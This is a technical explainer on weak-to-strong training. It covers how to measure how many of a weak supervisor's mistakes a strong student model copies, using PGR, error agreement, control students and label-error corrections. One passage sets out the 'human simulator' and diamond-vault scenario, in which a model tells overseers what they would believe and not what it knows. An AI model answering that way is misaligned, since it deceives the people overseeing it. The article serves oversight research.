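# Measuring how much strong AI models copy the mistakes of weak supervisors

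## What it means for a student model to copy its supervisor's mistakes

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model, the strong student, learns a task from the answers of a less capable one, the weak supervisor. Some of those answers are wrong, but the student trains on all of them as if they were right. Afterwards the student may do the task better than its supervisor, and it may also make some of the supervisor's mistakes on questions that neither model saw in training. Researchers want to know how much of the error carries over because people may become the weak supervisors, labelling the work of AI systems more capable than they are.

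The method comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI researchers trained models of the GPT-4 family on the answers of much smaller models from the same family. Later teams have repeated the design with newer models that anyone can download.

### Three training runs

An experiment starts with a task with known correct answers (the ground truth) and two pretrained models, which have learned from a large body of general text but not yet from this task. It then involves three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training that fits a pretrained model to one task.

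1. The experimenter fine-tunes the small model on ground truth. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor answers a fresh set of items. Its answers, right or wrong, are the weak labels, and the experimenter fine-tunes the large model on them. This is the strong student.
3. The experimenter takes another copy of the same large model and fine-tunes it on ground truth. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

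All three models then answer held-out items, which none of them trained on, and the experimenter scores them against ground truth.

Burns and colleagues tested this on 22 language benchmarks, all converted to yes/no questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. They split each language dataset in half, keeping items that shared a question or passage together, then trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. Without the split, the supervisor would label items it had trained on and get many right because it had seen the answers, so its ordinary mistakes would be missing from the labels. The labels for the yes/no tasks were probabilities, so the student could also learn how unsure the supervisor was. In chess, the label was the single move the supervisor rated most likely. They used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another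 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for the test.

The third run is possible only because the right answers are known. On a task that no person can judge, nobody could train the ceiling model or even score the student, so the experiment uses tasks that people can check as stand-ins for those they can't.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of the three runs is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

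PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) ÷ (strong ceiling − supervisor accuracy)

If a supervisor scores 70%, its student scores 75% and the strong ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 5 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that scores worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

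In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that scored 56.6%. The student, a simple classifier on top of a much stronger vision model, scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on ground truth. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and its own score with ground-truth training, a PGR of about 0.42. In their language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On the chatbot-preference task, the recovered share was usually about a tenth.

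PGR is noisy when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, because it divides by that gap. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 72%, one point of noise in the student's test score changes the PGR by 0.5.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still measured PGR with the same three runs, but used small open models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervising Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods by hand on a chat-preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. A group of AI agents worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. When the team applied one of the agents' best methods to Claude Sonnet 4.0 in Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

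### What flawed labels can teach

A student trained on mostly correct labels can learn to do the task, or it can learn to answer the way its particular supervisor does.

If the student already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, the labels only have to indicate which task to perform, and labels with 30% errors may do that well enough. Burns and colleagues found some support for this using linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Probes trained on ground truth averaged 72% accuracy on the strong model before fine-tuning and 78% after it was fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. Full fine-tuning on ground truth reached 82%.

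Some of these results may make the method look better than it is, because questions much like the benchmark items were probably in the pretraining text. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, since the strong vision model had seen no class labels before AlexNet's. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a larger two-layer network that learns from a smaller one specialised in a single task. The theory assumes that the larger network already knows where each task lies among its features, so it can explain how weak labels draw out knowledge but cannot show that a given language model has that knowledge.

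A student can start out worse than its supervisor and still end up better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that scores 60% by itself and reaches 75% after training on the labels of a supervisor that scores 70%. The paper proposes that this is possible because the trained student can combine its own broader knowledge with what the supervisor learned about the task from ground truth.

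Training directly rewards the other lesson, how the supervisor answers, because fine-tuning pushes the student to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted its labels would imitate the supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. The student can therefore outperform the supervisor only if it does not fully fit the labels, whether because the data are limited, because training stops early, or because some of the supervisor's mistakes are hard for that student to reproduce. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a mathematical version of that last reason. The student inherits the components of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another.

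Researchers have long worried that models will copy the mistakes of human supervisors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that learns to answer questions from answers people supplied. The model might learn to report what its own understanding of the world implies, or it might become a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude and gives that answer. The two behave alike where people are right, but the human simulator also copies people's errors, so it fits the training labels better.

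"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief tampered with the camera so that the picture still looked normal, a person watching would say that the diamond was safe. A human simulator, which answers as a person would, would say the same, even if the model had relied on the tampering to predict the picture. Copying matters for safety because people would most want a more capable system's answers on questions they cannot judge themselves, and on those questions a human simulator can only repeat what they already believe.

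How much wrong labels contribute to this worry is debatable. Christiano and colleagues thought they were the more tractable part of it. They suggested, for instance, penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and relabelling the few items that most influence the outcome. Perfect labels would not remove the problem, because a model that answers truthfully and one that predicts its supervisor's answers would then fit the labels equally well, and training might produce either. Burns and colleagues suggest that their own experiments may understate the danger. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say, whereas GPT-4's pretraining did not train it to predict a smaller model's answers.

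### Why accuracy cannot settle which was learned

Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 held-out yes/no questions and gets 700 right. Two students train on its labels, and each scores 75%. The strong ceiling is 90%, as before.

| Held-out items | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (700): student right | 700 | 525 |
| Supervisor right (700): student wrong | 0 | 175 |
| Supervisor wrong (300): student right | 50 | 225 |
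| Supervisor wrong (300): student wrong | 250 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| PGR | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same answer as supervisor | 95% | 60% |

Student A repeats 250 of its supervisor's 300 mistakes and makes no others. Student B's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's. It is wrong on a quarter of the items the supervisor got right and a quarter of those the supervisor got wrong. The two students have the same accuracy and PGR.

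If the supervisor checked the students' work, it would catch 175 of student B's 250 mistakes, because those are on questions it can answer. It would catch none of student A's mistakes, because every wrong answer student A gives is also the supervisor's answer. Student B is also more useful on questions the supervisor gets wrong, answering 225 of them correctly compared with student A's 50.

A method can even achieve a high PGR without using the weak labels or the student's knowledge. On a mathematics dataset, agents run by Wen and colleagues found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, and a method that exploits this pattern scores well.

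Measuring only how closely the student matches the supervisor would be no better. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studies distillation, in which one network trains to reproduce another's outputs. It separates fidelity (how well the student matches its teacher) from generalisation (how accurate the student is on unseen data). The students were mostly no larger than their teachers, so this is not a weak-to-strong result. In one test, the teacher and student were image classifiers with the same architecture. As the researchers gave the student more data labelled by the teacher, it agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate. The student had at first been more accurate than the teacher, which is only possible if the two sometimes disagree.

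*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) puts the relation in a formula for tasks with numerical answers. Write t₀ for the true answer, t for the teacher's, s for the student's and E for the average over items. Then

½E[(t₀ − s)²] = ½E[(t₀ − t)²] + ½E[(t − s)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

The left side is the student's error. The right side is the sum of the teacher's error, the student's distance from the teacher, and a term that depends on the direction in which the student departs from the teacher. This last term is negative when the departures tend towards the truth, and the student beats the teacher only if it is negative enough to outweigh the distance. As the student gets closer to the teacher, the distance and the last term both approach zero, so the student's error approaches the teacher's. A falling distance therefore doesn't show whether the student is getting closer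 to the truth.

### Memorised labels and repeated mistakes

A student can reproduce a wrong label from its training data without having learned to make that kind of mistake. Large networks can memorise individual training items, and a memorised wrong answer may never affect the student's answers to other items.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit addition problems and gave 5% of the problems a random wrong sum that differed from the correct one in every digit. Scored on the first digit of the answer, the models ended up near perfect at solving the correctly labelled training problems, reproducing the wrong sums, and solving new problems. Earlier, after about 4,000 training steps, they had given the right answer even to the mislabelled problems, though they had only seen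 wrong sums for them. They switched to the wrong sums only after about step 5,000. Even then, the correct digit was still visible in the middle layers for about half of the mislabelled problems, and later layers overwrote it.

These models had no supervisor, and their wrong labels followed no rule, so the errors could not carry over to new problems. A weak supervisor's mistakes, however, depend on the question. For example, a small model may go wrong on long questions or on those containing a negation. A student can learn this tendency and apply it to questions it has never seen.

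*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compares systematic and random errors, though its models train on their own earlier answers rather than a weaker supervisor's. The models worked on problems with increasingly long numbers. With the same amount of data and training, models that learned from self-generated labels did worse than models that learned from randomly corrupted labels of similar accuracy. The models could correct random errors but tended to keep their own systematic ones.

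Burns and colleagues also found that, in weak-to-strong training, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on held-out items often rose at first and then began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete. The student had not seen any item twice, so it could not have memorized individual labels through repetition. It was more likely learning the supervisor's errors as a pattern.

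Only mistakes on new items count as copying here. A student's fit to its training labels mixes memorised answers with learned tendencies, and counting shared mistakes on the training set cannot separate the two. The experimenter therefore has to collect the supervisor's answers on the held-out items too, as Burns and colleagues did. Error agreement is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers on those items that the student also gives.

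## Counting the supervisor's mistakes that a student repeats

Measuring error agreement requires the supervisor's answer, the student's answer and the correct answer for every held-out item. The supervisor must be the same fine-tuned model that wrote the weak labels. It should give its most likely answer each time, because a model that samples its answers may make a mistake on one pass and not on the next.

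The experimenter sorts the items into those the supervisor got right and those it got wrong, then counts how often the student gives the same answer as the supervisor in each group. Burns and colleagues plotted this agreement for each group and for all test items together.

### The arithmetic for two-answer tasks

Suppose every question has two possible answers. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, Ac the student's agreement with the supervisor where the supervisor is right, and Ae the error agreement. Where the supervisor is right, a student that agrees is also right. Where the supervisor is wrong, a student that disagrees must be right, because only one other answer remains. Adding up the two groups gives

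agreement = w·Ac + (1 − w)·Ae

accuracy = w·Ac + (1 − w)·(1 − Ae)

where accuracy is the student's. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

accuracy − agreement = (1 − w)·(1 − 2Ae)

The right side is positive when Ae is below one half, so agreement is lower than the student's accuracy exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

The two students in the earlier table were extreme cases. The two below, again called A and B, are more realistic. The supervisor still gets 700 of 1,000 items right, and both students still score 75%.

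| Held-out items | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (700): student gives the same answer | 630 | 560 |
| Supervisor right (700): student gives the other answer | 70 | 140 |
| Supervisor wrong (300): student gives the same answer | 180 | 110 |
| Supervisor wrong (300): student gives the other answer | 120 | 190 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is right (Ac) | 90% | 80% |
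| Error agreement (Ae) | 60% | 37% |

Student A corrects 120 of the supervisor's mistakes and gets 70 new items wrong, a net gain of 50. Student B corrects 190 and gets 140 new items wrong, also a net gain of 50. Accuracy reflects only the net gain. Each student is wrong on 250 items, so accuracy alone is compatible with any error agreement from 0 to 83% (250 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes).

Some papers report the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and overall agreement, but not error agreement. On a two-answer task, a reader can work it out by rearranging the last formula:

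Ae = ½ × [1 − (accuracy − agreement) ÷ (1 − w)]

For student B, (0.75 − 0.67) ÷ 0.3 is about 0.27, so Ae is about 0.37. This calculation works for a single dataset but not for medians across many datasets, because the median accuracy and the median agreement may come from different datasets.

The formula also helps interpret a result from Burns and colleagues. When they added a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confident answers of its own, agreement fell below the student's accuracy in a handful of settings. By the formula, the student in those settings repeated fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues described such a student as fitting the true concept better than the labels it trained on.

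### When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy

Burns and colleagues found that students trained without the confidence loss often agreed with their supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, across all tasks and model sizes. They took this as a sign that the students were imitating some of the supervisor's errors.

The comparison is useful because unrelated mistakes cannot produce that result when the supervisor is right more than half the time. Suppose a student is right with the same probability, a, whether or not the supervisor is right. Then Ac is a, Ae is 1 − a, and

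agreement = w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − a) = w − (2w − 1)·(1 − a)

If the student's mistakes were independent of the supervisor's, the two would agree less often than w, the supervisor's accuracy, as long as w is above one half and the student makes some mistakes. A 70% accurate supervisor and a 75% accurate student would agree 60% of the time. Student A agrees with its supervisor 81% of the time, well above the supervisor's 70% accuracy, so its mistakes must be linked to the supervisor's.

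The test works in only one direction, because agreement below the supervisor's accuracy, w, doesn't rule out copying. Student B's agreement of 67% is below w but above the 60% that unrelated mistakes would produce. Student B repeats 37% of the supervisor's mistakes, compared with the 25% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The test fails if the supervisor is right less than half the time, because even unrelated mistakes then push agreement above w.

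Models can also make the same mistakes without one copying another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of models on two public leaderboards, where no model supervised another. On Helm, where 71 models answered four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Pairs of more accurate models matched more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures.

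Two models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar text, because a question is misleading, or because the answer key is wrong. To estimate how many of the shared mistakes come from the supervisor's labels, researchers need a control student trained without those labels.

When comparing students, it helps to measure agreement with the teacher separately on the answers the teacher got right and those it got wrong. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies distillation rather than weak-to-strong training, reports that distillation raised students' agreement with their teacher mainly on the answers the teacher got wrong. The effect was larger when the teacher fitted its training labels less well. Comparison students often matched or beat the distilled ones on accuracy without showing the same pattern.

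### Questions with several possible answers

When a question has more than two options, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor may be wrong as well. A different wrong answer isn't a copy, so the supervisor's mistakes fall into three groups: those the student repeats, those it replaces with another mistake, and those it corrects. If D is the share it replaces with another mistake, then

accuracy − agreement = (1 − w)·(1 − 2Ae − D)

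Suppose a supervisor gets 300 four-option questions wrong. The student repeats 120 of those answers, gives a different wrong answer on 90 and corrects 90. Error agreement is 40%, but the student's accuracy is still lower than its overall agreement with the supervisor, because it repeats more mistakes than it corrects. With two-option questions, this happens only when error agreement is above one half. With four options, a reader also cannot calculate error agreement from the supervisor's accuracy, the student's accuracy and their overall agreement, because those figures don't show how often the student gives a different wrong answer.

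Some measures of similarity don't separate repeating the supervisor's wrong answer from giving a different wrong answer. Error consistency, for example, depends only on whether two models are both right or both wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* points out that two models that are always wrong but give different wrong answers would get a perfect similarity score. The experimenter should therefore save the answers themselves, not only whether each was right.

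When two models give the same wrong answer, the match is stronger evidence of a link between them if the question has more options. If two models choose independently and evenly among the wrong answers to a question with k options, they match with probability 1/(k − 1), or about 11% for ten options. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models with this rate on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which many questions have ten options. The least similar pair matched more often than the rate predicts by about three standard deviations, and the median pair by about 13.

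But models don't choose evenly among wrong answers. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, leaving out the passages the questions referred to and shuffling the options. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. A student and its supervisor may both choose such an option without the student copying, so 1/(k − 1) is too low a baseline for most real tests.

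### Top answers and probabilities

Counting only each model's top answer can exaggerate small differences between models and hide large ones. *Great Models Think Alike* gives two examples. If one model puts 49% on the first answer and 51% on the second, and another does the reverse, their top answers differ although their probabilities are nearly the same. If one model puts 99% on an answer and another puts 51% on it, they count as agreeing despite the large gap in probability.

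Alternatively, the experimenter can average the probability the student gives to the supervisor's answer over the items the supervisor got wrong. The two-answer formulas still hold if the experimenter also measures the student's accuracy as its average probability on the correct answer.

The metric in *Great Models Think Alike* uses both models' probabilities. It first multiplies the two probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models would match. This comes to 0.50 for the first pair above and 0.51 for the second, where counting top answers would give 0 and 1. The metric then corrects this figure for the agreement expected by chance from two independent models of the same accuracy. Uncertainty lowers the uncorrected figure even for a perfect copy. Two models that both split their probability evenly between the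 same two answers get only 0.5, so the same figure can come from a student that ignores its supervisor or from one that faithfully copies an unsure supervisor.

Top answers are easier to check by hand and make a reasonable main measure, with the probability version as a second. Burns and colleagues took a similar approach and found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's mistakes. The trend held when they used cross-entropy, a loss that depends on probabilities.

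### Training items as a second measurement

The main measurement is error agreement on held-out items, but it takes little extra work to measure it on the student's training items too, because the supervisor has already labelled them. If a student repeats 90% of the wrong labels it trained on but only 60% of the supervisor's mistakes on new items, much of the difference is probably due to memorisation. If the two figures are close, the student has either learned a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes or not yet fitted the individual labels.

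The figure for training items may not be close to 100%. In distillation experiments, Stanton and colleagues found that students' predictions could differ greatly from their teachers' even when the students had the capacity to match them perfectly.

### Two denominators

Error agreement is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats. Dividing the shared mistakes by the student's total instead gives the share of the student's mistakes that the supervisor also made. Student A repeats 180 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, or 60%, and those 180 make up 72% of its own 250 mistakes. For student B, the figures are 37% and 44%.

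Error agreement measures how much of the supervisor's error carried over. The share of the student's mistakes that match measures how many of them the supervisor would miss if it checked the student's work against its own answers. On two-answer tasks and others alike, the two are related by

matching share = Ae × (1 − w) ÷ (1 − student accuracy)

The two numbers can move in opposite directions as the student improves. Suppose a third student scores 90% and shares 80 of its 100 mistakes with the supervisor. Its error agreement is only 27%, so it has corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes. But the supervisor would miss 80% of the student's remaining mistakes, a larger share than for student A. Experimenters studying how well weak supervisors can oversee strong students should report both numbers.

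Kim and colleagues used another denominator, the questions that both models got wrong. On two-answer tasks the result is always 100%, because two wrong answers to the same question must be the same. With more options, it measures how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on those questions. In the four-option example above, the student and supervisor are both wrong on 210 questions and give the same wrong answer on 120 of them, so the result is 57%, while error agreement is 40%. Published claims that models agree on some percentage of their errors may use any of these denominators.

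### How many mistakes are enough

The precision of error agreement depends on the number of mistakes the supervisor makes, not on the number of test items. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error from using a limited sample, is

√(Ae × (1 − Ae) ÷ n)

where n is the number of supervisor mistakes. At an error agreement of 60%, this is about 3 points with 300 mistakes and about 7 points with 50. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 54% to 66% with 300 mistakes, and from 46% to 74% with 50.

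A test set that is large enough for one supervisor may be too small for another. With 1,000 items, a supervisor that scores 70% makes 300 mistakes and one that scores 95% makes 50. The more accurate supervisor would have to answer 6,000 items to make 300 mistakes.

Two students of the same supervisor answer the same test items, so an experimenter can compare their error agreement with a paired bootstrap. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare the accuracy of different models. The experimenter draws a new sample of items from the test set with replacement, recomputes both students' error agreement on it, and repeats this many times. If the middle 95% of the resulting differences excludes zero, the gap between the students is probably not an accident of which items were in the test.

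Pairing does not make up for a small sample. Philippov and colleagues estimated that, with a subset of 307 hard items, they could have missed a true accuracy gap of up to about seven points between two models. The supervisor in the example here made about as many mistakes. That is enough to show the 23-point difference in error agreement between Students A and B, but it might not be enough to show a difference of five points.

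These calculations treat the items as independent. If several questions share a passage, the experimenter should resample whole passages. The calculations also account only for variation from the choice of test items. A student retrained with a different random seed may repeat somewhat different mistakes, and measuring that variation requires more training runs.

### When the ground truth is wrong

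If a ground-truth label is wrong and both the supervisor and the student give the correct answer, the experimenter will score both as wrong and count a copied mistake. If the supervisor instead makes the same error as the label, a student that corrects it will seem to have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Wrong labels distort error agreement more as the supervisor becomes more accurate. Suppose 3% of the labels on a two-answer task are wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. If the supervisor is truly right 70% of the time, label errors make up about 7% of its apparent mistakes. If it is truly right 95% of the time, they make up about 37%. A perfect supervisor and a perfect student would have an error agreement of 100%, since every apparent mistake would be a wrong label.

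Philippov and colleagues show how large the effect can be on the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They started from a set of labels that other researchers had corrected in 2022 and picked out 363 suspicious items, which three lexicographers reviewed independently. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, leaving 4,861.

The team then scored the same model answers against three sets of labels. GPT-5.5 scored 85.4% on the original labels, 91.8% on the 2022 version and 95.6% on the new one. Between the 2022 labels and the new ones, 190 of its answers changed from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong. It had about 400 errors under the 2022 labels, so nearly half of those were mistakes in the labels. For ConSeC, an older and weaker system, 113 answers changed from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong.

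Claude Fable 5 gained 177 answers in the same step. Only 211 labels changed, so it and GPT-5.5 must have given the same corrected answer on at least 156 items. An experimenter who used the 2022 labels and treated one model as the other's supervisor would have counted all of these as copied mistakes, although neither model was trained on the other's answers in the study.

The review could only change labels disputed by a panel built mainly from versions of GPT-5.5, which may favour models like GPT-5.5. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were chosen, gained almost as much.

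Correcting the labels did not remove every shared mistake. In one sentence about a "negotiation text", all three leading models the team compared chose the same sense of "negotiation", which all three lexicographers rejected. On the hard items, the models agreed with one another far more than with the lexicographers, which the researchers attributed to shared biases.

Looking only at the mistakes that models share concentrates label errors further. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test set that people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among images that a single classifier got wrong, the share was 28%, and among those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, it was 61%. Guo relates these quantities with the formula

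θ = π·c ÷ f

Here π is the share of all labels that are wrong, f is the share of items that every model misses, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that every model misses, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the items that every model misses.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 labels in the example are wrong, and the supervisor and both students answered 33 of those items correctly. Then π is 0.05 and c is 0.66. For student A, f is 0.18, so about 18% of its apparent copies are label errors. Student B has fewer apparent copies, with an f of 0.11, so 30% of them are label errors. Suppose also that the supervisor was truly wrong on 15 of the other 17 items, and each student repeated 3 of those mistakes. Correcting the labels then lowers student A's error agreement from 60% to about 54% and student B's from 37% to about 29%.

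Ground-truth labels can also be wrong in preference tasks, where the ground truth is a person's choice between two chatbot replies. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of such choices. The auditors flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 191 labels as wrong. When the auditors checked the labels with two more models, at least two of the three agreed on 118 errors and all three agreed on 38, mainly because some models were stricter than others about calling a label wrong.

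Comparing the answers of many models can help find suspicious labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks to look for items on which stronger models were more likely to be marked wrong. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. A label is also suspect when nearly all models choose the same other answer. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, and in six of them the label was wrong or more than one option was correct.

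Relabeling only the mistakes that the student and supervisor share can only lower the error agreement, because every correction removes a mistake the student seemed to copy. A fairer method is to draw a random sample from each of the four groups in the table of students A and B and have people relabel it without seeing either model's answer. Using another model as the judge is cheaper, but that model may make the same mistakes as the student and accept them as correct.

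## Separating copied mistakes from those the student would make anyway

Student A repeats 180 of its supervisor's 300 mistakes, but it might have made some of them without seeing the supervisor's labels. Error agreement counts those mistakes along with the copied ones.

Kim and colleagues found that models that had not supervised one another made overlapping mistakes on multiple-choice questions, and this overlap also appears in other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models answered questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and they tended to go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The errors of two models correlated at about 0.65 on average, on measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.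 Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the overlap, since removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) found similar behavior in image classifiers. It compared sixteen networks with people who classified the same altered images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. In all three experiments, the errors of two networks overlapped more than those of two people, even after a correction for accuracy. None of the networks had supervised another, though all had trained on the same image collection.

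### Control students

To estimate how many mistakes the student would have made anyway, the experimenter trains a control student. The control starts from the same pretrained model and trains on the same number of items with the same settings, but without this supervisor's labels. The excess error agreement is the student's error agreement minus the control's. The explanations that this comparison rules out depend on which labels the control trains on.

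A strong model trained on ground truth serves as a control for shared difficulty. If it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor, the supervisor's labels cannot have caused that answer. This control needs no extra training because it is the same model used to measure the strong ceiling. The experimenter only has to save its answers on the held-out items.

However, the truth-trained control is usually more accurate than the student, and wrong labels of any kind can make a student worse at the task. A generally weaker student makes more mistakes on hard questions, which the supervisor also tends to miss, so the student's error agreement rises even if it has learned nothing about this particular supervisor.

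To measure the general harm from wrong labels, the experimenter can train a control model on the same number of wrong labels, placed at random. If the supervisor mislabels 30% of the training items in a yes/no task, the experimenter flips the true answer on a random 30%. When the weak labels are probabilities, a better method is to shuffle the supervisor's labels among training items that have the same true answer. The control is then trained on as many wrong labels as the student, with the same levels of confidence, but the mistakes no longer depend on the question.

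Supervisors may also have mistakes in common, since small models trained in similar ways tend to fail in similar ways. Training a control student on another supervisor's labels shows how many of the mistakes a student shares with its supervisor are specific to that supervisor. The other supervisor should be about as accurate, and preferably from a different model family. This comparison can understate copying, because a mistake that both supervisors make and both students copy cancels out in the subtraction. The clearest evidence therefore comes from questions that only one of the two supervisors gets wrong.

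### Splitting the loss of accuracy

In the running example, the strong ceiling is 90%, so the truth-trained control makes 100 mistakes on the 1,000 held-out items. Suppose 60 of them are on the 300 items the supervisor got wrong and 40 are on the other 700.

| Held-out items | Truth-trained control | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong where the supervisor is wrong (300) | 60 | 180 | 110 |
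| Wrong where the supervisor is right (700) | 40 | 70 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Error agreement | 20% | 60% | 37% |
| Excess error agreement | – | 40 points | 17 points |
| Accuracy lost to excess error agreement | – | 12 points | 5 points |
| Other accuracy lost | – | 3 points | 10 points |

Both students fall 15 points short of the ceiling. Student A makes 120 more of its supervisor's mistakes than the control does, which accounts for 12 of those points. Student B makes only 50 more, which accounts for 5 points, and loses the other 10 on questions that its supervisor answered correctly.

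On a two-answer task, the split follows from the formulas for accuracy. Let Ae′ and Ac′ be the control's agreement with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong and where it is right. Then

ceiling − student accuracy = (1 − w)·(Ae − Ae′) + w·(Ac′ − Ac)

For student A this is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.043, or 0.12 + 0.03. When a question has more than two possible answers, the right side has a third term, (1 − w)·(D − D′), where D is the share of the supervisor's mistakes on which the student gives a different wrong answer, and D′ is the same share for the control.

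A random-error control splits the loss further. Suppose it errs on 75 of the supervisor's 300 mistakes, compared with 60 for the truth-trained control. Noise in the labels accounts for 15 of the extra shared mistakes. That leaves 105 extra shared mistakes for student A (10.5 points of accuracy) and 35 for student B (3.5 points).

The other loss can also include copying. Suppose the supervisor gets half of the questions that contain a negation wrong, and the student learns from its labels to get all of them wrong. Half of the student's mistakes on these questions then count as other loss because the supervisor answered those questions correctly, even though its labels caused the mistakes. If the 140 mistakes in student B's other loss cluster in question types that the supervisor handles badly, the student has probably learned a cruder version of the supervisor's weakness.

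These figures are also net counts. Student A might have made all 60 of the control's shared mistakes plus 120 new ones, or none of the 60 and 180 new ones. The table would be the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to record, for each of the supervisor's mistakes, whether the control made it and whether the student did.

Comparing the student with a single control run question by question is unreliable, because training is partly random. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that fine-tuning on a different random half of the training data changed about 11% of predictions. On 1,000 items, that is about 110 answers, more than the control's total of 100 mistakes. A second control run may therefore miss a question that the first got right and the student got wrong.

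The experimenter should train several students and several controls with different random seeds, and record for each item the share of runs that got it wrong. Comparing the controls with one another also shows how much error agreement varies between runs. If two truth-trained controls differ by 5 points in their error agreement with the supervisor, an excess of 5 points in one student is weak evidence of copying.

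### What a correction for chance leaves in

Some researchers correct for accuracy with a formula instead of training a control. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues adapted from Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, starts from the observed overlap, c_obs. This is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. Two accurate models overlap a great deal by chance, so the formula subtracts the overlap expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

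c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

The result is 0 if the models overlap no more than chance predicts and 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same items.

Student A and its supervisor are both right on 630 items and both wrong on 180, so the observed overlap is 0.81. The expected overlap is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60, so the error consistency is 0.21 ÷ 0.40, or 0.53. For student B, the observed overlap is 0.67 and the error consistency is 0.18. The truth-trained control has an observed overlap of 0.72 with the supervisor and an expected overlap of 0.66, so its error consistency is also 0.18.

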